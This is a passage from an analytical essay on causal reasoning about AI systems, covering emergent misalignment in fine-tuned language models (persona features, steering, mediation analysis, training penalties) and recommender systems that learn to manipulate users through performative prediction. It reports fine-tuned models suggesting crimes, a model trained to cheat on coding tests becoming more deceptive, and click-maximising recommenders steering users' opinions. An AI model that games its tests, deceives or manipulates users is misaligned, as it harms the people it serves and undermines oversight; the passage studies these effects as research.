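In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what changed inside GPT-4o when they fine-tuned copies of it on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

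To compare the model before and after fine-tuning, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. The search had three steps:

1. **Compare.** From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test questions had increased most after fine-tuning.
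2. **Steer.** They added each feature to the original model's activity and subtracted it in the misaligned models, and kept the ten features that most strongly raised and lowered misalignment.
3. **Interpret.** They read the texts on which these ten features were most active.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several of the others were most active on sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from human text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give them. On this account, the model behaved badly on every subject because those characters do.

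Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four models and found similar features. Steering the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 away from a single feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. Steering a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 towards one feature raised them to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with randomly chosen features from the same candidate lists had almost no effect.

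Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find such directions more directly. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as "evil", and then its opposite. The difference in average activity gives a vector for the trait, as in the sentiment experiments. Steering against this vector after training reversed the unwanted change but made the model less capable. Steering towards "evil" during training worked better. Because the steering already supplied the trait, training did not need to change the weights as much to produce it, and the model behaved better once the steering stopped.

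### Why a narrow lesson might spread

A simple model with two variables shows how narrow fine-tuning could have broad effects. Suppose a network's tendency to give bad answers about code is p + c, where p is the strength of a persona that affects every subject and c affects only code. Its tendency to give bad answers about anything else is p. Both p and c start at 0, and the training examples require p + c to be 1.

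Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Here p and c reduce the error equally, so they rise together. If each moves by a quarter of the error, both go to 0.25, then 0.375, and eventually 0.5. The network has learned the lesson about code, and it now also has a tendency of 0.5 to give bad answers about everything else. Changing the training gives other results:

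| Training | Final p (other subjects) | Final c | Final p + c (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persona held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Experimenter adds 0.5 to the persona during training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Experimenter subtracts 0.5 from the persona during training | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The third row corresponds to Anthropic's method. An educational request would work the same way, because it already makes the insecure code likely and leaves less for training to change. The last row may explain why Drake and Eberstadt, as Nadaf reports, found that steering away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

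If the same amount of bad data covers four subjects, p ends at 0.8, because every example raises p but only a quarter of them raise each subject's own number. Nadaf found some evidence for this when spreading the data over four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers more than he expected from the subjects separately. But when another language model judged the answers, training on four subjects was not reliably worse than training on one.

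The two-number model conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's results on code, because it predicts that narrow and broad misbehaviour increase together. The persona may strengthen before anyone can see it in the answers, which could reconcile the two. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only when the share was between 25% and 75%. However, that experiment varied the data, not the length of training.

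Nadaf contrasts two theories of the spread. In the first, bad answers serve during training as evidence about who is writing, and the network already has a representation of the writer that it uses for every subject. In the second, training changes many weights that happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf found evidence that supports the first theory. Before any fine-tuning, a small set of directions distinguished reckless from careful speakers, and this set was much the same for four unrelated subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could also use a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

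But some of Nadaf's results favour the second theory. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version did, as the first theory predicts, but a first step on harmless chat pushed it further than either. Most of the initial movement is therefore unrelated to bad intent, and both theories are probably partly right.

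### Through the feature or beside it

These results suggest a single causal graph. The training data and training prompts affect the weights, the weights affect the persona feature, and the feature affects behaviour. Another arrow directly from the weights to behaviour represents every route that bypasses the feature. The user's question affects both the feature and behaviour.

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Let Y(new, old) be the rate of misaligned answers when a network has its new, fine-tuned weights but we set its persona feature to the values it has under the old weights. The other combinations work in the same way. The total effect of fine-tuning is then

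Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)] + [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)].

The first bracket is the effect that passes through the feature, and the second is the effect that does not. Suppose the original model gives no misaligned answers and the fine-tuned model gives them 30% of the time. If restoring the feature's original values reduces this to 20%, then 10 points of the effect pass through the feature and the other 20 do not.

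We can also give the original model the fine-tuned model's feature values. If this produces 5% misaligned answers instead of 10%, the new weights have also made behaviour more sensitive to the feature.

A researcher can do this experiment by running both models on the same text, copying the feature's value from one to the other at every token, and letting the rest of the network respond. Nobody can do the equivalent on one person in medicine, because a doctor cannot give a patient a drug while keeping her blood pressure exactly where it would have been without it. The researcher should repeat the test with random directions and check that the copied values don't act through a normally inactive pathway, as in the patching experiments on GPT-2 Small.

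Most steering experiments test whether a feature can cause misalignment, not whether fine-tuning caused misalignment through that feature. Steering can raise a feature until 62% of answers are misaligned, but fine-tuning may never have raised it that far. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature and how well steering with it produced misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best produced misalignment also could not consistently be used to remove it from the fine-tuned models.

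Nadaf came closer to the right test by removing the persona directions from an already fine-tuned model while it was answering. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%, and removing a direction is not the same as restoring its old value. Still, the result suggests that much of the effect in this model did not pass through these directions.

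When Nadaf removed the same directions throughout fine-tuning instead, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. The two results are compatible because removing the feature during training tests whether it was necessary for the misalignment to form, while removing it afterwards tests how much the finished misalignment depends on it. These tests concern different arrows in the causal graph. At each training step, the feature's activity helps determine how the weights change, and the new weights then determine the feature's activity at the next step, so the graph needs a new copy of the feature and the weights for every step, just as it needed new copies of the activations for every token.

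Even the test during training has a confound. Without the persona directions, the model's rate of bad advice on the training subject also fell, from 90% to zero. It may have avoided broad misalignment only because it had not learned to give the bad advice it was trained on.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, come closer to separating the broad effect from the narrow lesson. They fine-tuned a Llama model on bad advice and added a penalty whenever training moved any of 20 selected features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by only about 4%. Penalising random features worked much less well. This is good evidence that the broad effect normally forms through the selected features, and that the narrow lesson can form without them.

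However, the misalignment gradually returned over several passes through the data. To test whether the layers after the penalised one had learned to compensate, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, but the misalignment still returned. They then found new features in the penalised layer that could also control misalignment, and penalising the old and new features together kept it lower. Like the backup layers in the language model Chinchilla, these features could take over the function of others, but here training had to strengthen them first.

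The feature can also change without any change in the weights. *Persona vectors* reports that a prompt alone can activate the "evil" vector. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models given eight examples of bad financial advice in a prompt, without any fine-tuning. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, 32.4% of the scorable answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same text appeared as documents. The experiment measured only behaviour, so whether a persona feature mediated the effect remains to be tested.

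The form of the training data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Citing bad content in the training data as the cause is therefore too coarse, because the effect depends on whether the content appears as something the assistant would say.

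### Where the graph becomes coarse

The graph leaves out the random seed, although training on the same data with a different seed can lead to different behaviour. If we add the seed as another cause of the weights, the data and the seed together determine the result, apart from small irregularities in how the hardware does the arithmetic. But people who say that insecure code causes misalignment mean that it makes misalignment more likely across seeds, and Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs per model are a very small sample of seeds.

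The number of weights is harder to include. "Weights" is a single node in the graph but stands for billions of numbers, and larger models have more of them. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code. Intervening on a model's size would change which variables the graph contains, not just their values, so the claim that size increases misalignment is a comparison across many graphs. We could add size to a larger graph as a property of the training set-up, but then the weights node would have to stand for a different list of numbers for each size.

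A feature may also have no meaning for part of the network's history. Before any training, we can calculate the activity along the direction that will later represent a toxic persona, but the result represents nothing. This problem is less serious for fine-tuning, because the feature already exists when fine-tuning begins. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary of features from GPT-4o's early training data for this reason, and Nadaf extracted his directions before fine-tuning. But Nadaf's model had already been post-trained, so his experiments don't show whether the persona came from human text or from the attempt to train a helpful assistant.

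Features can also change meaning during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether this explained why the misalignment returned, since the penalty would have missed its target if the 20 features had come to represent something else. They think this is unlikely, partly because their dictionary still described the layer's activity well, but a dictionary can do that even if some of its entries have changed meaning.

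"Behaviour" is also a coarse variable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in markedly different ways, and that a low rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it had become more deceptive, and its toxic persona feature was more active. They also found that steering with this feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. A graph with a separate variable for each kind of behaviour would show which features cause which behaviours.

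Measures of recovery have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), recovery also seemed almost immediate, but the good examples differed from the bad ones in length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could repeatedly make the models misaligned. Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in the good answers these researchers had generated, not in the earlier studies' data. *An Emergent Mirage* shows that the form of the new data, rather than its good content, may cause a recovery, but it does not refute Wang and colleagues' result.

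These difficulties require a more detailed graph, or several graphs, but none of them reveals a causal truth that detailed graphs of the individual runs would leave unsettled. The independent-models answer needs further support, which the difference between a system's history and its mechanism may seem to provide.

### Training history and mechanism

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started its migration on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the days had grown shorter and a mass of cold air had arrived that evening. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so birds that left in time had more descendants. Mayr called the first kind of cause proximate and the second kind ultimate. He thought biologists often argued needlessly because they mistook answers to different questions for competing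 answers to the same question.

Niko Tinbergen, whose four questions He and colleagues recommend to AI researchers, divided the subject more finely in 1963. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues applied his scheme to machines in *Machine behaviour* (2019). For a model that fine-tuning on insecure code has made misaligned, the answers might be:

- **Mechanism:** a persona feature is unusually active and makes harmful answers more likely.
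- **Development:** fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened that feature.
- **Function:** the feature helped the network reproduce insecure code. The harmful answers to other questions had no function, because no training example called for them.
- **Evolution:** the model descends from earlier designs that developers copied and modified because they worked.

Biologists usually count mechanism and development as proximate, and function and evolution as ultimate. Training doesn't fit neatly into either group. It resembles development because it changes one system over time. But it also explains why the system's parts suit its task, as natural selection usually does for animals.

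The training history and the mechanism explain different things. The question "Why did the model suggest robbing a bank?" is about one answer, and once we know the weights and the prompt, the training history doesn't help us predict that answer. A network built by hand with the same weights would give the same answers. The question "Why does this model have a strong toxic persona when the original GPT-4o doesn't?" is about the weights themselves, and we can answer it only from the training history.

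Neither answer can replace the other. The same feature can become active through fine-tuning, steering or a prompt, so we can't infer the history from the mechanism. A summary of the history, such as "6,000 examples of insecure code", doesn't determine the mechanism either, because different seeds can lead to different results. But this doesn't support the independent-models answer, because each question is about a different part of one causal chain. Even the claim about function fits in the graph. It means that the weights changed as they did because the change reduced the training error. We can test this by altering how the training program calculates the error, which is an intervention on what Kenton and colleagues call a mechanism variable.

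### Selection and gradient descent

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection explains why an individual has its traits. Elliott Sober argued in 1984 that it doesn't. If a classroom admits only children who can read at a certain level, the admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam can read because of his lessons, and he would have read just as well somewhere else if the rule had been different. Similarly, Sober argued, selection explains why a population consists of animals with good eyes, but an individual animal's genes and growth explain why it has the eyes it does.

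Karen Neander replied that selection does more than filter, because it works in many rounds. Suppose an eye needs two mutations, A and then B. A million animals are born in each generation, one in a thousand has A, and B arises in one birth in a million. Only a thousand animals born in each generation have A, so an animal with both mutations should appear about once in a thousand generations. If selection first spreads A through the whole population, one should appear about once every generation. Selection therefore helps explain why such animals come into existence at all.

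Sober accepted that selection can make it likely that some animal will have both mutations, but denied that this explains why a particular animal has them. Part of the disagreement is about identity. If selection had gone differently, this animal would probably never have been born. There may then be no alternative in which the same animal exists with worse eyes, and so nothing about it for selection to explain.

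With gradient descent, the problem doesn't arise. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule as

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient,

where the gradient says how quickly the error rises as each weight increases. The rule contains no population and nothing that dies. It alters one set of weights repeatedly, as lessons alter what Sam can do. If Betley and colleagues had given the same copy of GPT-4o only secure code, that copy would have had different dispositions, so the training explains a trait of the individual in exactly the sense that Sober denied to selection.

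New traits also arise differently in evolution and in training. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, and selection acts on them afterwards. Gradient descent calculates each change from its expected usefulness, which depends on what the network already contains, so an existing persona feature can influence what the network learns next. This resembles Neander's point that one change can prepare the way for another, but here it happens within a single network.

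Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, because the program lets a model try different answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment draws on something already present in the model, since a score contains much less information than a written example. But the program is selecting among the answers of a single network, which it keeps changing.

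Developers also select between networks. If a company trains ten models with different seeds and releases the only one that passes its safety tests, the tests explain why the released model is safe, but not why its weights produce safe answers. Early stopping involves both selection and training. Schreiber and Goldstein save copies of a network during training and keep the last one that shows no misalignment. Their choice explains why users get a well-behaved copy, and gradient descent explains how that copy came to behave well.

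Biologists can rarely reconstruct every step of a lineage, but AI researchers can record every weight and update during training. Simon and colleagues therefore say that the obstacle to a theory of training is its complexity, not any hidden process. They expect the theory to resemble mechanics in physics, with laws about averages and other summary quantities instead of individual weights. They also want each law to follow from the basic rule for updating the weights. Such a theory would be an example of the linked-models answer, because researchers would derive many coarse models of learning from one detailed process. For emergent misalignment, researchers would need to derive the growth of a persona feature from the updates, and the two-number model does this only for an invented network.

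## A recommender system and its users

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers wrote the training data, the data changed the weights, and the experiment ended with the model's answers. A recommender system on a website learns from the clicks of people whom its earlier recommendations have influenced. Its behaviour therefore affects its later training data, so a graph of the network alone leaves out some of the causes of that behaviour.

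### Rewarding predicted clicks

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a recommender that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to suit the posts to her interests, but not to change her opinions so that she clicks more. The paper's graph has five variables. The user's original opinions affect a model of her opinions, which the recommender uses to choose posts. The posts and her original opinions affect her influenced opinions, the ones she holds after reading. The posts and her influenced opinions affect her clicks.

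Suppose the recommender can fill a user's feed with calm posts or angry ones. With her original opinions, she would click on 30% of calm posts and 20% of angry ones. A calm feed doesn't change her opinions, but an angry feed makes her angrier, and she then clicks on 50% of the angry posts. A recommender that maximises clicks will choose the angry feed.

Everitt and colleagues ask whether the recommender gains from the posts' influence on the user's opinions, separately from their other effects. Suppose we keep the angry feed but give the user the opinions she would have had after a calm one. She now clicks on 20% of the posts instead of 50%, so the influence on her opinions accounts for 30 percentage points. This is mediation analysis again, with her opinions in place of the persona feature. Everitt and colleagues call such a gain an instrumental control incentive. They also prove that it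 requires a path of arrows from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward, so we can often rule it out without any numbers.

Their remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still affect her opinions, but no arrow leads from those influenced opinions to the predicted clicks, so the incentive to influence her opinions disappears. In the example, the model predicts that she would click on 30% of calm posts and 20% of angry ones, so the recommender chooses the calm feed.

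This doesn't guarantee that her opinions stay the same, because the definition of the incentive doesn't cover side effects. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the predictions must be about the original user and exclude the effects of posts she has already read. They suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if people saw it on its own.

### The path through past users

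Kenton and colleagues object that companies commonly fit such predictors to past clicks, and that users' reactions to recommendations then affect the policy after all. With the numbers above, the path looks like this:

1. **Reactions.** Angry feeds make people angrier. This rule is the mechanism variable for the influenced opinions.
2. **Past clicks.** Earlier users with angry feeds therefore clicked on 50% of the posts, and those with calm feeds on 30%.
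3. **Prediction rule.** A predictor fitted to these records expects 50% for angry posts and 30% for calm ones. This rule is the mechanism variable for the predicted clicks.
4. **Policy.** Training for predicted clicks produces a recommender that chooses angry feeds.
5. **Posts.** A new user gets angry posts, even though the reward doesn't depend on what happens to her own opinions.

If angry feeds had left people unchanged, the records would have shown 20% for angry posts, and the policy would have chosen calm ones. The policy thus adapts to how recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence. If the predictor had learned from posts that people saw on their own, it would have predicted 20% whether or not angry feeds changed people, and the policy would not have depended on people's reactions to feeds.

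The original graph is the same for both ways of training the predictor. It describes one user's visit and leaves out the past users through whom the influence travels. It also treats the prediction rule as a fixed function. Adding mechanism variables shows the influence as an arrow from the reactions to the prediction rule and another from the prediction rule to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust an analysis based on the simpler graph only if nothing affects the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

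The disagreement is partly about which experiment we have in mind. If we hold the predictor fixed and change how new users react, the policy stays the same, as Everitt and colleagues' analysis implies, but if we change how everyone reacts and let the company refit the predictor, the policy changes. An ordinary graph could give both results if it included the past users and the fitting of the predictor. Both papers use graphs rather than measurements of a live recommender, so they show that the path can exist, but not how strong it is on any real site.

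### Retraining until the prediction comes true

The company will fit the next predictor to the new clicks that the angry feeds generate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this whole loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes a default more likely.

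Let θ be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a company uses that model. Retraining chooses the next model to fit the data that the current one produced:

new θ = the value that minimises the average error on D(old θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model back.

Suppose a site predicts how many hours a week its users will spend on sports videos, and recommends more of these videos when the prediction is higher. The hours they actually spend equal 1 plus half the last prediction. If the site starts with a prediction of 0, users watch for 1 hour, so retraining produces a prediction of 1. Users then watch for 1.5 hours, and after the next retraining, 1.75. The prediction's distance from 2 halves in every round, so it converges to 2, where the prediction produces the outcome it predicts.

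Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

When the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The slope of the error with respect to the parameters changes by at least γ per unit change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data. After each round, at most εβ/γ of the distance to the stable model remains. In the example, which uses squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is one half, so the condition holds.

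When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If the outcome were 1 plus 1.5 times the last prediction, the predictions would grow without limit, from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a loop that alternates for ever. A traffic app could create such a loop if all drivers took a road when the app put the chance of a jam below 50% and avoided it otherwise. A prediction of 0 would cause a jam, so retraining would change the prediction to 1. Drivers would then avoid the road, and the next retraining would change the prediction back to 0.

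These results measure changes in a model's parameters. This is awkward for neural networks because very different weights can compute the same function. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead treats the data as depending on the model's predictions. This seems right for recommenders, since users respond to what they see. Two networks that always make the same recommendations have the same effect on users, whatever their weights.

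A stable model does not always have the lowest error. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, half of a site's users are sports fans. A fan clicks on a video with probability 60%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the site's prediction exceeds 50%. Other users click with probability 40%, minus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction falls below 50%. The stable prediction for fans is 63.3%, which matches how often they then click. If the site instead predicts 70%, fans click 65% of the time, and the average squared error across all users falls from 0.232 to 0.230, provided the site shifts its prediction for other users symmetrically. The prediction for fans is now five points too high, but the error is lower because the site has made its users more predictable.

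Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal in this sense, and develop methods for minimising the error directly. Because these methods take the model's own influence into account, they give a recommender an incentive to manipulate users into clicking more predictably, which Everitt and colleagues wanted to prevent. Ordinary retraining also changes users, but each round treats the latest data as given.

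Language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models are in a similar loop. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 1% of sentences, a model uses it at rate p, and a share s of the next model's training text comes from this model. A model that simply copies frequencies will then use the phrase at the rate

new p = s × p + (1 − s) × 1%.

The sensitivity ε equals s. If half the text comes from people, any deviation from 1% halves with each new model. If all of it comes from the earlier model, ε is 1 and nothing returns the rate to 1%, so the phrase can disappear by chance. If a model uses the phrase in 1% of its sentences, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model trained on that sample would never use it. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse. Real language models learn from far more text and do more than copy frequencies, so the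 calculation illustrates the role of human text but doesn't predict how quickly anything would disappear.

### A chain in time and a circle

We can draw the loop between predictions and outcomes in two ways. Unrolled in time, it is a chain: the first prediction affects the first outcome, which affects the second prediction, and so on. This graph is endless but contains no circles. Alternatively, we can describe only the settled state, using one variable for the prediction and one for the outcome. The rules are

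prediction = outcome, and outcome = 1 + prediction/2,

so each variable affects the other. Both rules hold only when the prediction and the outcome are 2.

A circle of causes may seem paradoxical, since an event cannot help to bring about its own cause. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein and colleagues show how to interpret it. They prove that the cyclic model is an exact transformation of the chain under three conditions:

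- The rules are linear and form a contraction, which means that any two states of the system come closer together at every step.
- Random influences may differ from one system to another but stay constant over time.
- Every intervention holds a variable at the same value at all times.

The map between the models takes each history to the state it settles in. If the site always predicts 4, whatever the data show, the outcome in the chain is 3 in every round. Replacing the rule for the prediction in the cyclic model with "prediction = 4" also gives an outcome of 3. The arrows in the circle therefore summarise what happens in the long run if someone holds one of the variables fixed. They don't mean that two events cause each other at the same moment.

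The cyclic model depends on these conditions. If someone sets the prediction to 4 in every other round and lets the site retrain in between, the outcome alternates between 3 and 2.5 and never settles, so the cyclic model does not cover this intervention. If the outcome is instead 1 plus 1.5 times the prediction, the cyclic equations have a solution at −2, but retraining from 0 moves away from it. It is also a strong assumption that the random influences on people stay constant, since their circumstances change from week to week.

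The recommender's mechanised graph also partly describes a settled state, because Kenton and colleagues measure a policy by observing many rounds after learning has converged. "The policy" in this sense is undefined for a loop like the traffic app's.

### Intervening before and after a system settles

In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) asks when it is safe to experiment on a model of a system's settled state instead of on the changing system. It is safe if intervening and then letting the system settle gives the same result as letting it settle and then intervening. Dash proves that some systems violate this condition. The condition resembles the one for causal abstraction, with settling in place of translating between levels. Dash returned to the subject in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005).

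A recommender with a target can illustrate the problem. Suppose a site's goal is for each user to watch 10 minutes of sport a day. One user watches 4 minutes unprompted and another minute for each clip the site recommends. Every night, a program increases the number of clips by half the day's shortfall in minutes. It recommends 0 clips on the first day, then 3, then 4.5 (on average), and eventually settles at 6, when she watches 10 minutes.

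In the settled state, two equations hold:

viewing = 10, and viewing = 4 + clips.

Only viewing appears in the first equation, so that equation determines viewing, and the other then determines the number of clips. If we read causes off the equations in this order, viewing affects the number of clips but not the reverse. This graph gives the correct answer to some questions, such as what happens if the user's own interest rises from 4 minutes to 5. The site will end up recommending 5 clips, and she will still watch for 10 minutes.

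But the graph is wrong about direct interventions on either variable:

| Intervention | Settled-state graph | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Fix clips at 2 | She watches for 10 minutes | She watches for 6 minutes |
| Limit viewing to 8 minutes | The site recommends 4 clips | The site adds a clip every night without end |

Fixing the number of clips disables the program that kept viewing at 10. Limiting the user's viewing leaves the program running but unable to reach its target. Dash's main example, a gas under a movable piston, also has both kinds of failure. Fixing the force on the bottom of the piston leaves the system with no equilibrium.

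Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to the target program, because the program isn't a contraction. If viewing is held fixed, two copies of the program that start one clip apart stay one clip apart forever. But in the earlier loop, fixing either variable immediately determines the other.

This is a practical problem for anyone who learns causes from data. An analyst with records of many settled users would find that they all watch for 10 minutes, however many clips they get. She might conclude that recommendations have no effect on viewing, even though the program chooses them so that their effect makes up for each user's lack of interest. Dash simulated a filling bathtub to test how measurement affects such conclusions. As he varied the time step, his method recovered four different causal structures, each correct for its own timescale. He also argues that systems that fail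 his condition are common. All the systems in the class he identifies contain feedback, though he doesn't prove that feedback is necessary or sufficient for failure.

Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, accepts that the two models are incompatible but rejects Dash's condition. One model is right if we fix a variable, and the other if we let it vary. Weinberger sees no basis for preferring either, so a model can be adequate even if it fails to predict interventions on the variable we let vary. In the site's case, the settled-state graph is right for someone who wants to know how the program will respond to a change in users' interests, but wrong for someone who plans to switch the program off.

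This is closer to the independent-models answer than anything in the previous cases, since the two models disagree about whether clips affect viewing. But the chain in time gives the results of both experiments, including the night-by-night changes that neither settled-state model contains. Weinberger's argument seems to establish that neither coarse model has priority over the other, but it does not rule out a structure that underlies both. It also shows that a linked-models answer cannot rely on one coarse model for every purpose.

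### Where the system ends

The chain also depends on Perdomo and colleagues' assumption that the same model always produces the same data, whenever a company deploys it. This assumption can fail if users remember what they have seen. If a month of angry feeds leaves people angrier for a year, a calm recommender will get different clicks after that month than it would have before. The model then has no single distribution D(θ), and "the data that this model produces" is ambiguous. We can repair the definition by adding people's current opinions as another variable, but a rival site or an election might also change how people respond.

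Even in a fixed environment, "the model's effect" can mean several things. When the site with the sports videos has settled at a prediction of 2, these are all correct answers:

| Comparison | Effect on weekly hours |
|---|---|
| Set the prediction to 4 for one round, then resume retraining | +1 in that round, fading to 0 |
| Hold the prediction at 4 permanently | +1 in every round |
| Retrain the settled model | 0 |
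| Use the settled model instead of one that predicts 0 | +1 |

None of these compares the site with one that has no recommender. A site without one might have a better search page, and its users might watch more than they would with a recommender that predicts 0. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that every case in Perdomo and colleagues' framework includes a deployed model, so we cannot use the framework to define the effect of deployment. The paper adds a variable for whether anyone uses the model, and separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it.

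The results of experiments on live sites also depend on where we draw the boundary. Suppose the site shows recommendations to only half its users but fits one prediction to everyone's data. Users without recommendations watch for 1 hour. The average outcome is then 1 plus a quarter of the prediction, so the prediction settles at 1.33 instead of 2. Users with recommendations watch for 1.67 hours, so the measured effect is 0.67 hours. If the site showed recommendations to everyone, the effect would be 1 hour. The experiment underestimates this by a third because the users without recommendations lower the prediction for everyone else. Randomly choosing who gets recommendations does not remove the error, since the two groups affect each other through the shared predictor.

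Simulations avoid this difficulty by assuming how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues retrained a credit-scoring model on real records of loan applicants, but programmed the applicants' reactions. To get a better score, each simulated applicant changed features such as the number of open credit lines, each in proportion to the weight the model gave it. These changes did not affect the applicant's likelihood of default. Such a simulation can test how retraining behaves under the assumed response, but not whether real applicants respond that way. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, work on performative prediction generally assumes that people's responses change smoothly with the model, while related approaches start from what people want. In both cases, the response is the part of the causal graph that researchers cannot determine by inspecting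 the network.

This weakens the most obvious form of the one-graph answer. The graph of inputs, weights and activations determined every causal claim about the pair-comparison network. A recommender's graph determines what it will show a given user, but not what the user will do next or what the recommender will learn from it. A defender of one graph therefore has to add the users, the company's retraining schedule and anything else that affects either. Researchers can inspect every weight of the recommender, but they have to estimate how its users respond from experiments like the one above.

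Needing a larger graph is different from needing an independent one, though a defender of independent models might object that this enlargement has no natural end, so no single graph ever settles the claims. If a rival site draws users away whenever the recommender predicts more than 3 hours, a graph without the rival gives the wrong outcome for a prediction of 4 hours, unless we read it as a claim about what happens while the rival does nothing. Read this way, the smaller graph is still true, and we can get the same result from the larger graph by intervening to keep the rival inactive.
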